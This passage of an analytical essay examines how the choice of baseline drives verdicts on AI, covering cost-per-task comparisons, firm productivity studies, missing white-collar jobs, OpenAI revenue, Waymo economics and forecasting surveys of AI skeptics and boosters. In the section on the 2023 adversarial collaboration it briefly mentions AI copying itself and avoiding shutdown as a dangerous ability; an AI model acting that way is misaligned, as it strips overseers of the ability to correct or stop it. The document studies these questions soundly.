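The expert's work cost $361 per task and the review $86. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, so it was 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody checked its work. With a success rate of 39%, its expected cost including review was about $307, a saving of 15%. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so its expected cost was about $402, or 11% more than using no AI. At these prices, trying a model saves money only if it succeeds on more than about 24% of tasks.

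The 15% saving depends on the baseline as well as the model. The calculation assumes that nobody reviews the expert's work. If that work also needed an $86 review, GPT-5 would save about 20%. However, experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If the reviewer missed those failures and each one cost $3,000, the 15% saving would disappear.

The same arithmetic applies to freelance projects. Suppose a client spends $150 on an AI attempt and pays a freelancer $633 if it fails. At Fable 5's success rate, the average project would cost about $683, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At Fable 5.2's rate, it would cost about $521, a saving of 18%. But for a $200 project, trying AI first would cost a third more than hiring the freelancer straight away, even at Fable 5.2's rate. AI attempts may now cost less than $150, since Anthropic's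 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per token, but the client's time checking the work would add to the cost.

### Output, hours and pay at firms that use AI

AI can make tasks cheaper without making a firm more productive or its staff better paid. The clearest null result comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes among workers who did and did not take up chatbots, and also compared workplaces that did and did not encourage their use. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

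The users reported saving about 3% of their working hours. A saving that small can easily be lost to longer breaks or more careful work, and it had little effect on their pay. The study used surveys from 2023 and 2024, so it covers chatbots but not the agents of 2026.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of about 7,000 office workers at 66 firms, half of whom received Microsoft's AI assistant. Regular users of the assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work they did. This may be because people can answer email faster on their own, whereas shortening meetings or dividing work differently requires colleagues to change too.

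Economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated in early 2025 that US workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. Both figures rest on workers' own estimates, and programmers' estimates of their own time savings were badly wrong in METR's trial. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) compares the bank's research on workplace adoption with the industry's claims and concludes that the reality falls short for now. Compared with a baseline of no AI in 2022, the same 1.4% would be a fast start.

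*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% at European firms, with no fall in employment. More productive firms tend to adopt AI first, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would exaggerate AI's effect. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. This method works only if whatever drives adoption in America affects European productivity through AI alone, which is hard to verify.

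Executives mostly report no such gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. Both results can be right, because a manager might not notice a 4% gain. The firms Chen and Stratton studied produced more code but barely more finished software, which is consistent with either result.

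Rising budgets for freelance work are also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on projects that involve AI. Those clients may have had bigger projects to begin with. To show that AI raised freelancers' total income, researchers would need to know what the same clients would have bought without it.

### The argument that gains lag behind adoption

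Patwardhan and colleagues cite electricity and computers to argue that a technology can work for decades before it changes an economy. The electrification of factories is the standard example. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. Output rose substantially only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. By this argument, firms that give everyone a chatbot but keep the same meetings and approvals are still at the first stage.

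Hong and colleagues' rival explanation is that the AI has not been good enough. If a person still has to find and fix mistakes in everything the AI produces, a firm saves little however it organizes itself. Once a model is good enough at a task, the firm can hand it over, as Epoch has begun to do with basic charts.

If the need to reorganize work limits the gains from AI, firms that keep using the same model should gain more each year as they adapt, and firms that redesigned their work should pull ahead of those that only bought subscriptions. If model quality is the limit, gains should jump when a better model arrives, even at firms that change nothing else. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing firms that upgraded at different times, but models have improved so fast that few firms have used the same one long enough for this comparison.

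Evidence could also refute the lag argument, for example if firms that had redesigned their work around AI still produced no more than similar firms after several years. Without a deadline of this kind, the argument can explain any disappointing result. The executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, which provides a rough deadline. Ordinary swings in national productivity could hide a gain that small, so the test would have to use data on individual firms.

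### Missing white-collar jobs

Estimates of national job losses also depend on the baseline. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that US white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 and was 1.5 million below the level predicted by the pre-pandemic trend. If employment was on trend in April 2023, the other 800,000 are jobs that the trend would have added since then but that were never created.

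Companies hired heavily after the pandemic, so a count that starts in 2023 may begin from an unusually high level. The trend line avoids that problem but assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace, despite higher interest rates and changes in the workforce. Neither baseline estimates what would have happened without AI. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

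The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported mounting evidence in September that the overall recovery had regained momentum. Total employment therefore shows no alarming effect from AI, though a graduate looking for office work may have a very different experience.

Comparisons within firms come closer to the counterfactual. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest US payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. A general hiring freeze alone would not explain this pattern, but a slump in junior technology jobs unrelated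 to AI could explain part of it. Pay changed little, so a study that measured only wages would have missed the effect.

The Danish null result is consistent with this because it concerns workers who already had jobs. Employers can stop recruiting beginners without changing existing staff's pay or hours.

### OpenAI's revenue

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, which is some evidence that they expect to gain from it. But judgments of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 depended on what it was compared with.

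| Compared with | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|
| Two months earlier | Roughly unchanged, at about $50 billion a year |
| The third quarter of 2025 | Almost three times as much, at $10 billion for the quarter |
| The $70 billion a year reported in September | 29% lower |
| Its own costs | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter |

The first row comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The quarterly figures are from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Two flat months are weak evidence about a year's growth. If OpenAI's revenue stays at an annual rate of $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, it will take in $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. But many flat months would be a serious problem for a company that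 needs its revenue to catch up with its spending.

The apparent drop in OpenAI's annualized revenue from $70 billion is mostly a change of metric. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Any comparison of the two companies has to count these sales the same way for both.

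OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in during the quarter. That spending includes research on future models, so the ratio doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each customer. It also doesn't show whether customers gain more than they pay. If investors are paying for part of the service, a customer can save money on a product whose full cost exceeds its benefit, and the saving may disappear when prices rise.

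### Robotaxis as a business

Waymo reported about 500,000 paid rides a week in early 2026. That winter, the fare-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in the San Francisco area cost $19.69 on average, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. Some riders were evidently willing to pay extra to have no driver, although tips to Uber and Lyft drivers may reduce the difference.

With a fleet of about 3,000 cars, each Waymo car gave roughly 24 rides a day and took in about $470. If a car and its sensors cost $150,000 (an invented figure) and lasted five years, the vehicle would cost $82 a day. The remaining $390 or so would have to cover charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots and support. Empty driving raises several of those costs. Waymo's cars drove nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, or about eight miles per paid ride. In California, about half of the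 miles were without a passenger.

Remote staff are probably a small part of Waymo's costs. The company told US senators in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars, whereas a taxi company needs a driver in every car.

Waymo as a whole still appears to lose a lot of money. At those prices, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $510 million a year. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller ventures, lost about $7.5 billion in 2025, of which $2.1 billion was a charge for Waymo employees' pay. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of the rest. Much of the spending pays for development and new cities, so a car could cover its own daily costs while the company loses billions. A city deciding whether to license the service can mostly ignore that loss, since Alphabet's shareholders bear it, unless the city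 plans to cut bus routes on the assumption that today's fares will last.

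## Surveys, forecasts and debates between skeptics and boosters

Two commentators can reach opposite verdicts on Waymo without disputing any figures if one cites Alphabet's losses and the other cites Waymo's injury record. If most disagreement about AI were like this, it would shrink once everyone answered the same question with the same definitions. Several studies come close to testing this, and prominent writers on both sides have made dated statements that show which baselines they use.

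### The baselines each side uses

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized AI companies' claims for years, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) and then held it to four other standards. He wrote that Claude had not worked alone, because Alpöge guided it for months, and that it was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything people can, because AGI would not have needed the guidance. He added that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the 250,000-page proof and that it had not rescued the stock market.

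"AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with earlier technologies that spread gradually, such as electricity and the internet. "AI 2027", published the same month by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. It mainly compares AI with top human experts, as company leaders often do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who forecast in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".

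Skeptics therefore tend to ask what AI achieves unaided or adds to the economy, and boosters tend to ask how close it is to the best people. Boosters need not welcome the progress they expect, and "AI 2027" warns of its dangers. But exceptions are easy to find. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compares AI with past technology, as some skeptics do, yet expects it to be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could soon outscore the best humans on every major benchmark. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, by 2030. But his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) agrees with skeptics that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive at work, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar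 jobs.

These are a handful of well-known writers, and a match between their baselines and their verdicts doesn't show that the baselines led to the verdicts. Someone who already thinks AI is overrated may choose a baseline that makes it look bad.

### What the rival authors agree on

In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop at which the participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

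| Subject | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within a decade | Its effects would not be normal | Whether it is likely |
| Existing benchmarks | AI may outscore the best humans on all of them by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
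| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether a fix will take up to ten years or much longer |
| Overall importance | At least that of the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Safety | Nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |

The two teams use different baselines in their writing, but they agreed about most of the next few years once they had defined their terms. They still disagree mainly about what happens when AI can do AI research. "AI 2027" predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need to learn from real-world use to limit the pace. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they explain why a middle ground is hard to find.

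Some of the agreement comes from cautious wording. Both teams call it "possible" that AI will outscore the best humans on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but one reader could take "possible" to mean a 20% chance and another a 90% chance.

Opposing sides can also share a mistaken forecast. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the AI needed 88 hours. The proof may already refute the joint forecast, depending on whether mathematics counts as science and on how much people contributed to the proof. Mathematicians dispute the extent of that contribution.

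### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether long discussion narrows disagreement about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts on AI or its risks. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

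Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the concerned group's forecast and the skeptics' shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the concerned group's final forecast was still 167 times the skeptics'. Discussion may not have caused even this reduction. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention that AI risk received from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

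The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, did not seem to be strong sources of the disagreement.

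Both the skeptics and the concerned group in this project expected substantial AI progress. The skeptics put the chance of AI surpassing human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045, and the skeptics expected it in 2450.

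Each group started from a different historical comparison. The skeptics noted that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that died out when humans reached new continents. The organizers could set the wording of the question, but participants still decided for themselves which part of history was relevant to it.

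### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. It includes over 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Experts who were asked the same questions gave different answers. One question was whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, but a quarter of experts gave it at least 81% and another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI substantially helped to solve one of the seven, Navier–Stokes, 14 years before the deadline.

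The panel also expected slower progress on METR's time horizon, this time measured at an 80% success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

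Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions, had settled five predictions and marked four of them as missed, including Musk's. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its count probably exaggerates how often forecasters in general are too bold.

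Experts have changed their predicted dates for AGI, but it is hard to tell how much of the change reflects evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether researchers had learned something or were repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. LEAP's median in spring 2026 was 2050, which was 24 years away, just as 2047 was in 2023. However, LEAP's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The panel answered before the mathematical results of that autumn.

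Even a carefully worded survey can give a false impression of what experts think. LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute behind LEAP first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic pointed out that the two differ, because a panelist would answer 23% whether certain or barely confident that this share would choose the scenario. The institute corrected its report. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario.

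### Economists asked to assume the same AI

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The forecasts may differ because the forecasters are imagining different AI.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario and then forecast the US economy under it. This let the researchers separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about how capable AI would affect the economy.

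In an invented example, three economists each expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens, for an average forecast of 2.2%. The second also expects 4% growth but gives rapid progress a 30% chance, for an average of 2.6%. The third agrees with the first about the 10% chance but expects 12% growth, for an average of 3%. The third economist's forecast is the highest, even though the second thinks rapid progress is more likely.

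Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts was the same kind as the third economist's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that in the rapid scenario the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year. Economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%. Some expected energy shortages, slow adoption or an aging population to hold growth back, while those with the highest forecasts stressed scientific breakthroughs.

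This is strong evidence that people can agree on what AI can do and still disagree about its economic effects. It is weaker evidence about public arguments, because the respondents were mostly specialists and each scenario combined many abilities that might not arrive at the same time.

### The AI effect and moved goalposts

Boosters have long complained that skeptics change their standards whenever AI meets them. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Douglas Hofstadter popularized a version of the remark in a 1979 book, with "AI" in place of "intelligence". The same year, Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, described how each time a computer did something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. This pattern is now called the AI effect.

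But people can have good reasons to change a standard, such as when a program passes a test by a shortcut. *Summits and Goalposts* separates good reasons from bad ones with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles to their model to fit what they saw, but these additions predicted nothing new. When later astronomers found Uranus off its expected path, they proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and a colleague with a telescope found Neptune there.

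The idea suggests four questions when applied to AI. Did the critic admit that AI had met the old standard? Is there a reason for the new standard other than a wish to keep the old verdict? Did the critic say in advance what would meet it? Would the critic apply the same standard to people, or to a result they liked?

The ARC-AGI benchmarks do well on these questions because each version came with a theory of what AI systems lacked and a score that would prove the critics wrong. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills, using puzzles that people find easy. The best systems at the time scored about 5%. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, and Chollet acknowledged a major advance but denied that o3 was AGI. ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025 with puzzles that required models to combine several rules, and the best models took about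 a year to approach human level. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is interactive and tests exploration, goal-setting and planning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it that spring and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

A skeptic can still misuse the series by citing only the latest low score. Its designers look for tasks that people can do and models can't, so the first scores on a new version will be low no matter how much AI has improved. The time each version lasted is more informative, and it fell from about five years to one.

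The Riemann proof is a harder case. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't meet this standard. Proposing a definition after the result invites suspicion, but this standard is older than the result. Philosophers raised a similar objection to the four-color theorem, which two mathematicians proved in 1976 with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could by hand. An AI could also meet the standard by producing a proof that mathematicians can learn from. Because a computer has checked the Riemann proof, the definition would be evasive only if it were used to doubt that the hypothesis is true. By contrast, Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people had named this problem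 for decades beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Boosters also change the standards by which their predictions are judged, usually by changing a date. For example, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published their median dates for strong AGI alongside "AI 2027" and revised those dates within the year.

| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
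| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

None of the three had 2027 as a median, so it is unfair to treat the title as their forecast, although the title makes that mistake easy. They openly published the old and new dates side by side. Their explanation, that events and a better forecasting model had changed their minds, is too vague to check by itself. A forecast that moved two to four years later every year would be impossible to refute, but Kokotajlo's has since moved earlier. In November 2026 he gave a more than 50% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

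Amodei's defense of his forecast about AI-written code is weaker, because he limited the forecast to Anthropic and some other companies only after the deadline had passed.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's later dates

On November 13, 2026, Patel announced that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

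Patel cites three reports from inside AI companies. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI coding agents most heavily went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures usage rather than results, and the Anthropic figure depends on what counts as leading.

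AI's progress in mathematics also strongly influenced Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, he argues, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its models, so a system that tirelessly tries many ideas could be enormously valuable.

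His argument depends on AI research being nearly as easy to check as mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company may have to train a large model to learn whether an idea works at scale. If experiments limit the pace of AI research, producing ideas faster will help less than it does in mathematics.

Two weeks later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks AI that improves AI could produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months, even with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil's main doubt is about this feedback loop. He thinks the evidence is too thin to give such a speedup more than a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

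Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so he is hardly a skeptic about what it can do. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. Moving from 20% to 50% would take evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. For the median skeptic in the 2023 project to reach the concerned group's final forecast, that ratio would have had to be about 200.

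### Rival explanations for the disagreement

*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, classifies the premises of the arguments as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Choosing a different baseline is like using a different definition, because the baseline determines what someone means by "good" or "disappointing". A disagreement could instead come from factual, causal or moral premises.

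Some public arguments about AI arise because people disagree about the facts. Marcus, for example, was correcting people on social media who thought AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own. Factual disagreements explain much less of the debate among specialists. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" describe current AI in similar terms, and the participants in the 2023 project had read the same background material.

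The best-supported explanation for these disagreements is that people extrapolate differently from much the same picture of AI. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a feedback loop, and Karger's economists disagree about what capable AI would do to growth. The joint statement records disagreement about what would follow the automation of AI research. Better measurements of today's models will settle these disputes only if they also help predict what comes next.

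Distrust affects which evidence people accept. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) complained that the company had not disclosed its method or its failure rate. Marcus thought the system might be a real step toward AGI but could equally be a clever technique that works only in mathematics. OpenAI could resolve this complaint by publishing more. In the 2023 project, the skeptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument but said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger.

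Company leaders make bolder forecasts than LEAP's median expert, and an obvious suspicion is that they do so because they need investors. But LEAP found little difference between professions. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This doesn't rule out financial bias among the leaders, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at the five leading companies LEAP named. People who run AI companies may also have joined the field because they were already optimistic. Erdil works at one of those five companies and expects full automation later than Patel, who doesn't. Skeptics have financial interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are turning their essay into a book.

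Values seem to matter more for what people want done than for what they predict. In Karger's study, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance and the public gave it 59%, yet 57% of the public supported a job guarantee and only 14% of the economists did. Some of that gap may come from disagreement about whether a job guarantee would work. In the 2023 project, one skeptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

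None of these studies shows how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. To measure that, researchers would have to show randomly assigned groups the same AI results with different baselines, then ask for an overall verdict and a forecast. The experiment with Swedish doctors, who reacted differently to two descriptions of the same benefit, suggests that the verdicts would differ. It is less clear that the forecasts would. Patel moved his date for superintelligence several years closer while still holding that today's models learn too poorly to replace most office workers.
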